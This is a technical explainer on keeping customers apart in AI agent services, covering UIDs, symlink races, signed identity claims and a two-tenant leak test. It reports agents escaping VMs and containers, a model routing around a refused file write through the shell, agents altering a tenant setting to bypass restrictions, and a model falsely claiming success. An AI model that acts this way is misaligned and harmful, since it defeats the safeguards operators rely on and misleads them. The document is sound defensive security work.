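A microVM also can't protect files that the host shares with it. On Macs, Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, ran commands in a Linux virtual machine. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that the virtual machine had write access to the Mac's files through a mount that only the guest's root user could enter. Researchers at Accomplish AI connected a folder and sent the agent one short message, and the agent used a kernel flaw to become root in the guest. It could then reach anything that the logged-in Mac user could.

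The researchers announced this on 23 July 2026. SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* calls the flaw a zero-day, meaning one with no fix yet, but also says that the kernel's developers had fixed it in mid-June. The guest was still running a vulnerable kernel. The attack didn't have to break the hypervisor, because only file permissions inside the guest kept the agent away from the Mac's files. The case weakens the assumption that only a determined human attacker will exploit a kernel flaw, because here the agent did it. A service that uses microVMs should attach only one customer's workspace to each, so that a command that becomes root there can't reach other customers' files.

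## Failures in which the kernel did as it was told

Customers' data can also leak when the kernel has no flaws. The kernel compares a process's UID with the permissions on a file, and trusted programs set both. If one of those programs picks the wrong UID, opens a file on a customer's behalf or grants too much access, the kernel can enforce the permissions correctly and still give one customer access to another's data.

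### Choosing the wrong account

A supervisor must identify which customer sent a request before it can choose an account. Often another program logs the customer in and passes the identity to the supervisor. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3600* (2026) describes how this went wrong in Open WebUI (CVE-2026-59224).

Open WebUI forwards its users' terminal requests to a separate terminal service. It sent each user's ID as plain text, with no signature to tie the ID to the person who had logged in. For ordinary web requests, Open WebUI put the correct ID in a header, but the terminal service couldn't verify who had written it, so anyone who could reach the service by another route could claim to be any user.

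For interactive terminals, a logged-in user could forge the ID through Open WebUI itself. Open WebUI built the terminal's address from a user-supplied session identifier, then added the user's real ID at the end. It didn't check the session identifier for characters with special meanings in web addresses, so a user could insert a false user ID there. The terminal service used the first user ID in the address, which was the false one.

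The attacker could then reach another user's terminal container. An attacker who also had the identifier of an active session, which might appear in a shared chat, could join that user's live terminal. The advisory rates the flaw 8.0 out of 10. It affected installations of every version before 0.10.0 where a coordinator assigns terminal containers by user ID. The forged header could also work wherever the terminal service trusts it.

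Version 0.10.0 encodes the session identifier and rejects the special characters. This closes the route through Open WebUI, but SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-59224* still recommends signing the identity. OSV's advisory suggests a short-lived signed claim containing the user's ID, the time of issue and the name of the terminal server it is meant for. Open WebUI would compute the signature with a secret key shared only with that server. The server would repeat the calculation and refuse the request if the results differed. A user who changed the ID couldn't produce a matching signature, and a copied claim would soon expire.

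The advisory concerns terminal containers, not separate accounts in one container. But the same error would defeat separate accounts just as completely. Suppose customer 1041's request reaches the supervisor labelled as customer 1014's:

1. The supervisor looks up customer 1014 and finds UID 10002.
2. It drops root correctly and starts bash as UID 10002 in customer 1014's workspace.
3. The command opens `invoices.csv`. The process and the file have the same UID, so the kernel allows it.
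4. The supervisor sends the output to customer 1041.

Landlock rules and private mounts wouldn't help, because the launcher would set them up for customer 1014 too. A microVM for each customer wouldn't help either, because the request would go to the wrong microVM. Open WebUI recommends a container for each user when users don't trust each other, and the flaw bypassed that protection without breaking the container's isolation.

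When the flaw became public on 9 July 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation, according to the flaw's official CVE record. The advisory shows that this failure is possible in a product people use, but not how often it happens, because nobody has published how many installations were vulnerable or how many users tried to exploit the flaw. A successful forgery might also be hard to find afterwards, since the terminal service's log would show the victim's ID.

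The same part of Open WebUI had other flaws. According to GitLab, Open WebUI at first forwarded paths unchecked, and a later check missed dots encoded twice. The developers then decoded each path up to eight times. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59221* (2026) reports that a path encoded nine times still got through until version 0.10.0. These checks have the same weakness as filters on shell commands, because another program interprets the text again later. A supervisor avoids the problem if it accepts only a customer number and looks up the account and path itself.

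That number also has to come from a trusted source. Codex's command-line version once set its sandbox's boundary from a value the model had generated. Since version 0.39.0, it has used the directory where the user started the session, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-59532*. An agent service should likewise identify the tenant from the login, never from a command, a tool's arguments or the conversation.

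A signed claim would also strengthen the small root launcher described earlier, which runs commands for any customer the unprivileged code specifies. If the login server signed each claim and the launcher checked it, an attacker who took over the unprivileged code could act only for customers whose current claims passed through it. HS256, the method in the advisory, uses the same key to sign and check claims, so the unprivileged code must never hold that key.

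### The confused deputy

Supervisors also handle tenants' files, often as root, when they deliver finished reports, make backups and delete old workspaces. A tenant who can't open a file may be able to get the supervisor to open it.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) named this problem with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of a compiler there could choose a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept statistics. According to EPFL, the company's billing records were in the same directory, and one user chose the billing file for the debugging output. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked the compiler's permission.

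In an agent service, a symbolic link can play the part of the file name. Suppose a command in customer 1041's workspace creates this link:

```
report.pdf -> /srv/work/1014/files/invoices.csv
```

If `report.pdf` is a symbolic link to customer 1014's invoices and customer 1041's commands try to open it, the kernel denies access. But if the supervisor opens it as root to deliver it to customer 1041, the kernel follows the link and allows the read, so customer 1041 receives customer 1014's invoices.

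NanoClaw, a program that runs agents in containers, had nearly the same flaw before version 2.1.17. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-56692* (2026), the program outside the container checked only an attachment's name before copying it, so an agent could attach a link to any file that program could read and obtain its contents.

Writing through a symbolic link can be worse, because it can give a user root access. GCVE's *UNIX Symbolic Link (Symlink) Following* includes a flaw in Incus, which manages containers and virtual machines for many users. A user confined to one project could supply an image whose backup file was a link to a file on the host. Incus later wrote to that file as root, which let the user run code as root. The flaw scored 9.9 out of 10 for severity, and version 7.3.0 fixed it. The page also lists a flaw in openSUSE's package for Suricata, a network monitor. The package's installation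 script changed the ownership of files as root, which let the `suricata` account use a link to become root. A service takes a similar risk when it repairs the ownership of a workspace after a UID change.

One sandbox escape in Claude Code required two processes. A command inside the sandbox could create a symbolic link to a location outside the workspace but couldn't write there. Claude Code itself, running outside the sandbox, could later write to a path that went through the link. Corgea's *Sandbox Escape via Symlink Following Allows Arbitrary File Write Outside Workspace* points out that neither process could have written to that location independently. A test of either process alone could therefore have missed the flaw.

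GCVE's page lists 327 vulnerabilities of this type, too many to blame on a few careless developers. The page doesn't count the programs that handle links correctly, so we can't calculate a failure rate from it.

### Why checking the path first doesn't work

Resolving every link and checking that the result is inside the workspace before opening the file does not fix this if the tenant can still change the workspace. As Wick (2026) explains in *How hard is it to open a file*, a process can replace a directory in the path with a link after the check, and the privileged program then opens something else. Bishop (1995) analysed such races in Unix programs in *Race Conditions, Files, and Security Flaws*.

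Developers who know about the problem can still get it wrong. Flatpak, which Wick maintains, runs desktop applications in sandboxes on Linux. Its developers had built a library for handling files safely, yet most of the problems found in a recent security review were of this kind, and one allowed a complete escape from the sandbox. The command `flatpak run` was written for a trusted person at a keyboard. When another component later began calling it on behalf of sandboxed applications, the old code still trusted the paths it received. A developer could introduce the same flaw into a supervisor by turning an administrator's script into a tool for the model.

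*Path Safety “in the Trenches”* (Sarai, 2026) lists 14 vulnerabilities in container software from 2017 to 2025 that came from unsafe handling of paths. Two were among the runc flaws of November 2025. In both, a process swapped a file for a link while runc was setting up a container.

### Opening a tenant's file safely

The simplest defence is for the supervisor to give up its own authority before it touches the file. To deliver a report, it can start a helper under the tenant's account and read the helper's output:

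```
setpriv --reuid=10001 --regid=10001 --clear-groups \
  --inh-caps=-all --bounding-set=-all --no-new-privs \
  --reset-env cat /srv/work/1041/files/report.pdf
```

If `report.pdf` is a link to customer 1014's invoices, `cat` prints "Permission denied", as it would in the model's own command. It doesn't matter when the tenant creates the link, because the kernel checks UID 10001's permissions when `cat` opens the file. The supervisor should set a time limit, since a tenant could put a named pipe at that path and make `cat` wait forever. Open Terminal originally worked this way.

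The same method works for backups, uploads and deletion. Deleting a workspace as root is risky if a background process is still running, because the process could swap a directory for a link partway through and redirect the deletion to another customer's files. The supervisor should first kill the tenant's processes, then have a helper running under the tenant's account empty `files`. The helper may need to restore write permission on directories where a command removed it. Root then only has to remove the empty directory.

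Some programs can't change accounts for every file. They can use `openat2`, a system call that opens a path relative to a directory the program already has open. The program first obtains a descriptor for the workspace, which identifies that directory even if somebody later renames it. It then asks the kernel to enforce limits while resolving the rest of the path:

```
int ws = open("/srv/work/1041/files",
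              O_PATH | O_DIRECTORY | O_NOFOLLOW);
struct open_how how = {
  .flags = O_RDONLY | O_NONBLOCK | O_CLOEXEC,
  .resolve = RESOLVE_BENEATH
};
int fd = syscall(SYS_openat2, ws, "report.pdf",
                 &how, sizeof(how));
```

The first step is safe because root owns the directory above `files`. The choice of limit matters in the second step. The Linux kernel's header file defines several:

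| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| `O_NOFOLLOW` | refuses a link only if it is the last part of the path |
| `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` | refuses a link anywhere in the path |
| `RESOLVE_BENEATH` | refuses any link, `..` or absolute path that leads out of the directory |
| `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` | treats the directory as the root, so absolute paths and `..` stay inside it |

`O_NOFOLLOW` alone isn't enough, because a tenant can put the link earlier in the path. Refusing all links is the strictest choice, but it can cause errors because people use links widely, according to the manual text that CS50 hosts. Software projects often contain links between their own files. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` allows those links and still blocks the one to customer 1014.

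None of these settings detects a hard link. The kernel's `protected_hardlinks` setting should cover that case. After opening the file, the supervisor can also confirm that it is an ordinary file owned by UID 10001.

`openat2` needs Linux 5.6 or later (neilbrown, 2022, *The trouble with symbolic links*). Sarai recommends using it or his library libpathrs, which can also delete directory trees safely and works from Go and Python. Both protect only code that uses them. Wick warns that a program can open every file carefully and then call a third-party library that opens a path in the ordinary way. A helper running under the tenant's account protects against that too, so it is the better default.

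### Trusted tools that run what the agent wrote

Many development tools read settings from a project's directory, and some of these settings name a program to run. If a trusted tool outside the sandbox reads settings from the agent's workspace, the agent can use them to run its own code outside the sandbox without breaking any rule.

Pillar Security tested this in four coding tools: Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, report seven ways across the tools' boundaries and sort them into four patterns:

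| Pattern | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Lists of forbidden operations | the sandbox allowed everything that its developers hadn't thought to block |
| Project settings that act as code | a tool outside the sandbox ran something that the agent had written |
| Commands approved by name | a command that looked read-only could do more with certain arguments |
| Powerful background services | the agent asked a service outside the sandbox, such as Docker, to act for it |

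Vendors fixed five of the seven flaws. Google accepted its two in Antigravity as valid but rated them lower, because an attacker would need to trick the user or get them to trust a repository containing injected text. Pillar has a commercial interest because it sells monitoring for this kind of problem, but the fixes confirm that most of the flaws were real. All four products run on a developer's own computer, and none of the findings involved one customer reading another's files.

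The second pattern is the most likely to matter in a service with separate accounts. Such a service may have programs that index workspaces, check them for viruses, show previews or display the state of a Git repository. If one of these runs as root and executes code from customer 1041's workspace, that code has root's access to every other workspace. The kernel checks the UID of the process that runs the code and keeps no record of who wrote it.

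An administrator can cause the same problem by opening a tenant's project in an editor to investigate a complaint. Git guards against part of this by normally refusing to work in a repository that belongs to another account, but administrators sometimes turn off the check because it interferes with their work.

Cohen and colleagues advise running such helpers under the same policy as the agent where possible. This is fairly easy with tenant accounts, because the launcher that starts the model's commands can start the preview program or the virus scanner in the same way. Harmful settings in the workspace then let a tenant do only what its own commands could already do.

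### Access granted too widely

Codex's separate accounts on Windows needed extra read permissions for ordinary development tools to work. According to Gadget Hacks' *OpenAI Codex Windows Sandbox*, users complained on GitHub in February 2026 that the sandbox accounts could read `C:\Users` and everything below it, and in some cases entire secondary drives. On a computer with several users, that would have included other people's files.

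People noticed because other software stopped working. OpenSSH refuses to use a private key that other accounts can read, so SSH connections failed. One user traced faults in the Vivaldi browser and in Cricut Design Space, a craft program, to the changed permissions. Reinstalling the programs didn't help, and the permissions remained after users uninstalled Codex. OpenAI replied that the broad read access was unlikely to change soon and that users could switch to the weaker sandbox, which doesn't use separate accounts.

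These individual complaints don't show how many computers had the problem, but OpenAI's own records confirm part of them. On 26 February, OpenAI changed *windows-sandbox-rs* (2026) to stop giving the sandbox accounts access to the SSH directory and a few others, citing the complaint about SSH keys. In April, it removed the permission on the user's whole profile directory, which it called "the broadest bad grant". Codex now grants access to individual folders inside the profile and leaves out sensitive ones, including any named in the user's SSH settings. This is narrower than the arrangement Wiesen describes, but the accessible folders can still contain private documents.

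A service could make the same mistake on Linux. If a monitoring program can't read some workspaces, an administrator might add a group containing all tenants to every access list, or apply a permission to `/srv/work` and everything below it. Customers' commands would keep working, and few programs check the permissions on their own files as OpenSSH does, so the open workspaces might go unnoticed.

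Leftover permissions are more dangerous on Linux too. Windows doesn't reuse the identifiers of deleted accounts, so an old entry there admits nobody. A Linux access list stores a UID, and an old entry for UID 10001 would admit the next customer who received that number. The mode of a directory doesn't always reveal such an entry. If `/srv/work/1014` has mode 0710 and somebody adds an entry that lets UID 10001 pass through, the mode still shows 0710. The following command, run as root, lists only files and directories with extra entries:

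```
getfacl -R --skip-base /srv/work
```

The service adds no such entries in the layout described earlier, so anything the command prints above a tenant's `files` directory needs an explanation.

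## Tests of whether the isolation holds

### Sankar's checklist

To test his design, Sankar starts a Docker container with all five layers switched on and runs seven manual checks. The checks take a few minutes and show whether a change has broken the setup.

| | Check | Expected result | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | call the proxy's status page | "ok" | whether the proxy replaces a wrong tenant identifier |
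| 2 | look through the processes' environments during a request | no `AUTH_TOKEN` | secrets under other names |
| 3 | find the tenant accounts in `/etc/passwd` | UIDs of 10000 or more | whether the model's commands run under them |
| 4 | list the directory that holds the tenants' directories | mode 0700 for each one | files that commands leave elsewhere |
| 5 | list tenant B's directory as tenant A | "Permission denied" | opening a file whose name A knows |
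| 6 | contact an outside website as tenant A | "Connection refused" | IPv6 |
| 7 | call the proxy's status page as tenant A | "ok" | whether the other local ports are closed |

Only check 5 has one tenant try to reach another's files, and it can pass for the wrong reason. `ls` also fails on a directory with mode 0711, where tenant A could still open a file by name. Check 4 would show that mode. The published command also uses a relative path, `tenant_B/`. If the tester runs it from root's home directory, `ls` prints "Permission denied" even though no `tenant_B` exists there, because tenant A can't search root's home directory. The tester should use the full path and first confirm that tenant B can list the directory.

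The expected result in check 6, "Connection refused", doesn't match Sankar's own firewall rules. That error normally means that something sent a reply rejecting the connection. His rules drop the packet without a reply, so `curl` should wait until it times out. `curl` may also fail earlier, when it looks up the website's address, because the same rules drop the tenant's DNS queries. A tester who sees "Connection refused" should find out what sent it. Root should make the same request as a comparison, because if the container has no internet connection, tenant A's request will fail whatever the firewall does.

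Sankar runs checks 5 to 7 with `runuser` from a root shell, which skips the code that decides which account belongs to which customer. A service that confused two customers' identities, as Open WebUI did, could pass all seven checks. None of the checks looks for another customer's data in command lines or `/tmp`, or for processes left running after a request.

### Test prompts and a planned adversarial agent

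Sankar also keeps a set of test prompts. Some contain injected instructions, such as a request for another tenant's data, and others use empty or very long tenant identifiers. He checks that the model stays in its workspace and follows its prompt's rules on identifiers and authentication. These tests can reveal that a new model follows these rules less reliably, but they don't test the file permissions, because a model that behaves well never tries to open the wrong file. He gives no results.

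Sankar is also developing an adversarial agent, which would log in to a test copy of the service as one tenant and try to get another's data. Many sessions would run at once under different tenants and record which layer stopped each attempt. His list of attempts includes other tenants' workspaces, symbolic links, outside websites, and the environment and memory of the container's first process. It doesn't include command lines, shared temporary files or leftover processes, although a model might try them anyway. He expects a model to find combinations that a fixed script would miss. That is reasonable, but the agent is still a plan and has no published results.

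### The nearest controlled studies

There seems to be no published controlled study of separate accounts for AI agents. Such a study would run several customers' agents on one machine, with and without separate accounts, and count how often one customer's agent read another customer's files.

The closest experiment tested database tools instead of files. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) reports 373 trials with eight model configurations. In one version, the model named a tenant in each call, and the server checked that the user was entitled to that tenant's data. The user's login covered several tenants, as an administrator's might. In 41 trials, the model had a plausible reason to request data outside the tenant it was working for, and it sent such a request in 26 of them. The server returned the data every time, because its check was correct and the login covered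 the other tenant.

Baig and colleagues then removed the tenant from the tool's inputs, so that no call could name one. In 12 of 56 trials, agents got around this by changing a stored, writable setting that specified which tenant they were working for. A service that uses separate accounts likewise has to keep its record of each customer's UID where no tenant's command can change it.

Tests of document search are less directly relevant. *Securing the Agent* (2026) describes a test with three invented tenants, 100 documents for each, and 300 attempts per configuration to find another tenant's documents. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) counts six papers on escapes and adversarial tests. One of them, RedCode, uses more than 4,000 cases to measure whether agents will run code known to be risky. Another, SandboxEval, tests for data leaks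 and unauthorised file changes in a framework that runs model-written code. Both test what an agent or its code does to the system around it, without comparing ways of keeping customers apart.

### A refused write that succeeds through the shell

Li and colleagues ran 13 experiments on Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Gemini CLI 0.62.0. Each run began in a fresh container with no internet access, and all three programs used the same model, gpt-6.1-sol. In some runs a script replaced the model, which showed whether the program itself would block an action regardless of the model's choices. In others the model chose the actions, and the researchers repeated each of these runs five times.

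In one experiment, three programs tried to write a file outside the workspace in bypass mode, the most permissive mode tested. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked the write, even when the path went through `..` or a symbolic link. The other two programs' file tools allowed it. A shell command could write to the same place under all three programs.

The real model used this workaround without any help. In all five runs with Gemini CLI, it wrote the file through the shell, and in four of them it did so after the file tool had rejected the write. This required no attack on the program, because the model tried another tool to finish its task.

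Li and colleagues' results show why a check inside one tool is weak. With separate accounts, the kernel would have treated both attempts alike, but they didn't test how well that arrangement works.

Network access had the same gap. The web-fetching tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked the address, but a shell command reached an internal machine in all three programs. With the real model in control, Codex CLI's agent contacted that machine in five of five runs and Gemini CLI's in one of five. Claude Code's agent never tried, so its five runs don't show whether anything would have stopped it.

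Three other findings matter for a service with tenant accounts:

- When Claude Code's agent stopped a background task, the program reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running. This happened in all five runs. Codex CLI stopped its task properly, and Gemini CLI had no tool for stopping one. A supervisor therefore has to kill the tenant's processes itself.
- Any process could read the environment of another process with the same UID, including API keys. When asked to read such a secret, Codex CLI's agent printed it in five of five runs and Claude Code's in four of five, while Gemini CLI's masked it every time. A service that runs the whole agent program under the tenant's account would expose the program's own key to the tenant's commands.
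- Text that the agent had fetched stayed in the session transcript after the task ended, in 15 of 15 runs. If a service stores transcripts outside the workspace, deleting the workspace leaves that text behind, and the transcripts need the same separation between customers as the files.

Li and colleagues calculate that five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 57 per cent, so five runs can't establish that something always happens. The scripted results are more reliable because the same commands produce the same outcome each time.

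### What Sandlock's restrictions cost

Wang and Zheng measured how much their tool Sandlock slows commands down on a workstation with a six-core processor, 8 GB of memory and Linux 6.18. For start-up times, they took the median of 20 runs. A trivial command took about 6 milliseconds under Sandlock and about 44 times as long under Docker, or roughly a quarter of a second.

That difference would noticeably slow an agent that runs dozens of short commands a minute if each command started a new container. A service that keeps a container running and starts commands inside it, as Sankar's does, incurs the startup delay only once.

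For longer work they used Redis, a database that handles many small requests:

| | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write requests per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | about 76% of the unsandboxed rate |
| Read requests per second | 73,900 | 74,200 | about 76% of the unsandboxed rate |
| Time within which 99% of requests finished | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms | about three times as long |

The differences between the first two columns are too small to mean anything. But Sandlock slowed network traffic when its supervisor had to inspect each message. A small message and its reply took 55 microseconds instead of 20, while Docker took 19. The extra delay would be negligible in an API call that lasts 100 milliseconds.

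Wang and Zheng also list approximate start-up times for other sandboxes: 30 milliseconds for Bubblewrap and similar tools, 100 for Firecracker and 200 for gVisor. These three figures are rougher because their own benchmarks cover only Sandlock, Docker and an unconfined process.

Their ten enforcement checks tested both allowed and forbidden actions where possible. For example, a process could read a file inside its permitted area but not one outside it, and could connect to a listed address but not to an unlisted one. This is good practice, because a sandbox that blocked everything would pass a test of only forbidden actions. Two more checks confirmed the limits on memory and the number of processes. But the people who built the tool chose all the test cases.

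No comparable timing exists for separate accounts. Changing the UID takes only a few system calls, so the cost per command is probably small.

### Models that escape from containers

A container that holds many tenants' accounts also has to stop commands from reaching the host. The University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built the SandboxEscapeBench benchmark to measure whether models can escape from containers. In each of its 18 tasks, the model has a shell in a container with a deliberately planted, publicly known weakness and has to read a file on the host. The host is itself a virtual machine, so a model that escapes the container is still confined.

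*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) tested each model five times on every task. The original runs allowed 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Stronger models came out in the following two months, and the researchers tested those with up to 100 million tokens.

| Planted weakness | GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
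|---|---|---|
| a common configuration mistake | high success rates | solved every task at least once |
| a known flaw or mistake that takes several steps to exploit | 40% of attempts | solved every task at least once |
| one of the hardest flaws, in the kernel or in software that manages containers | no successes | solved every task at least once |

Across all tasks in the original runs, GPT-5 succeeded in 50 per cent of attempts and Opus 4.5 in 49 per cent. Claude Haiku, a smaller model, succeeded in 18 per cent, and GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights anyone can download, succeeded in 16 per cent. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

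Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so even the best model in the table is already eight months old. Part of its lead may come from the larger token limit. The benchmark can no longer measure how much better newer models are, because Mythos Preview solved everything in it.

Every container in the tests had a known weakness, nobody was watching, and the model knew that its goal was to escape. In most tasks it also had root inside the container, which a tenant's command shouldn't have. The percentages therefore don't measure the chance that a model would escape from a well-maintained service. The easy tasks are still worrying because they include an exposed Docker socket, which some installations of Open Terminal also provide, and a writable mount of the host's files.

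The models also found four routes that the researchers hadn't intended, two of which used the virtual machine's default login details. Several of the newer models crashed their own sandbox while trying an exploit. On a shared machine, a crash like that could stop every customer's work even if no data leaked.

Some models failed in ways that could also affect Sankar's adversarial agent. GPT-5.2 stopped trying before its tokens ran out in 92 per cent of its failed attempts, while Opus 4.5 never did. DeepSeek-R1 falsely claimed success in 87 per cent of its failures. A test that uses a model as the attacker therefore has to record what the model tried and judge success by whether it retrieved protected data. Marchand and colleagues judged success by checking for an exact string from the host's file.

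They advise developers to assume by default that ordinary Docker isolation is insufficient. They also cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it to remove further privileges.

Products that run agents' code vary more than their labels suggest. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, installed five of them on the same physical machine with default settings and ran 28 probes in each for information about the host:

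| Product | Type | Probes that revealed host information |
|---|---|---|
| e2b | microVM | 0 |
| microsandbox | microVM | 0 |
| arrakis | microVM | 1 |
| gVisor | its own kernel for system calls | 2 |
| Daytona | container | 10 |

Daytona exposed details such as the processor model, total memory and disk serial numbers. None of this is customers' data, but two tenants who see the same serial number can tell that they share a machine. More seriously, Daytona started its containers in privileged mode, which switched off Docker's usual filter on system calls, and an operator couldn't change this without editing the source code. Andronchik and Lokhmakov assumed an operator running untrusted code on its own machines, and explicitly left out attacks by one tenant on another.

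### A test with two tenants

A service's operator can test the separation between customers with two dummy accounts. One account leaves marked data in four places, and the other tries to read it. The example uses customer 1014 (UID 10002) and customer 1041 (UID 10001) on a test copy of the service.

Both customers should log in normally and send their commands through the supervisor, so that the test includes the choice of account. Each should first run `id -u`, which must print the expected UID.

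Customer 1014's workspace needs this script, saved as `plant.sh`, with a different random string in place of each marker:

```
cd /srv/work/1014/files
echo FILE_MARKER > marker.txt
chmod 0644 marker.txt
echo TMP_MARKER > /tmp/marker.txt
mkdir -p site
echo WEB_MARKER > site/marker.txt
python3 -m http.server 8000 --bind 127.0.0.1 \
  --directory site >/dev/null 2>&1 &
sleep 300
```

Customer 1014 starts the script with `bash plant.sh ARG_MARKER`, which puts the fourth marker in the process's arguments. The other three markers are inside the script so that they don't appear in the arguments. The script waits five minutes because a quick process can finish before anyone looks. Li and colleagues missed one of 15 short-lived processes when they sampled the process list.

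While it waits, customer 1041 runs:

```
cat /srv/work/1014/files/marker.txt
ps axww -o user,args
cat /tmp/marker.txt
curl --max-time 5 http://127.0.0.1:8000/marker.txt
```

The test program then searches the output for the markers. Customer 1041's commands must not contain the markers themselves, or `ps` would list them as part of those commands and the test program would report a leak that didn't happen.

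| Planted data | Result with separate accounts and 0700 workspaces alone | Result with private mounts and separate process and network namespaces |
|---|---|---|
| file in the workspace | "Permission denied" | "No such file or directory" |
| process argument | the marker appears | only customer 1041's own processes appear |
| temporary file | the marker appears, or "Permission denied" with a umask of 077 | "No such file or directory" |
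| local service | the marker appears | "Connection refused" |

The service passes only if none of the four markers reaches customer 1041. If it relies only on accounts and workspace permissions, with the usual umask and no firewall, three of the markers should reach that customer. For the local service, "Connection refused" is the correct result in the last column because nothing is listening on customer 1041's private loopback interface. With a firewall like Sankar's, `curl` should time out after five seconds instead.

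A failed read proves little unless the data was there to read. The script should therefore read back both files, its own arguments and the web page before it sleeps, and report that it found all four markers. It also helps to deliberately remove one protection, for instance by giving both customers a shared `/tmp` again, and confirm that the test detects the leak.

Once customer 1014's request has ended, an administrator can look for leftovers as root on the host:

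```
ps -u 10002 -o pid,args
```

If the container has a user namespace, the host will use a different number for UID 10002. The list should be empty apart from its heading, and `/tmp/marker.txt` should be gone. The script deliberately leaves its web server running, so the server will still appear in the list if the supervisor doesn't clean up.

The service should repeat the test with the customers' roles reversed. It should also repeat the test after every change to the launcher or the container image, and after a restart in which the customers return in a different order. If several containers share storage, the service should also run the test with the two customers in different containers, because the same UID may belong to a different customer in each.

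This script checks only the routes that its author thought of, so an adversarial agent like Sankar's would be a useful addition. It would need many sessions, because even if 100 independent sessions produced no leak, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent per session, at the 95 per cent confidence level.
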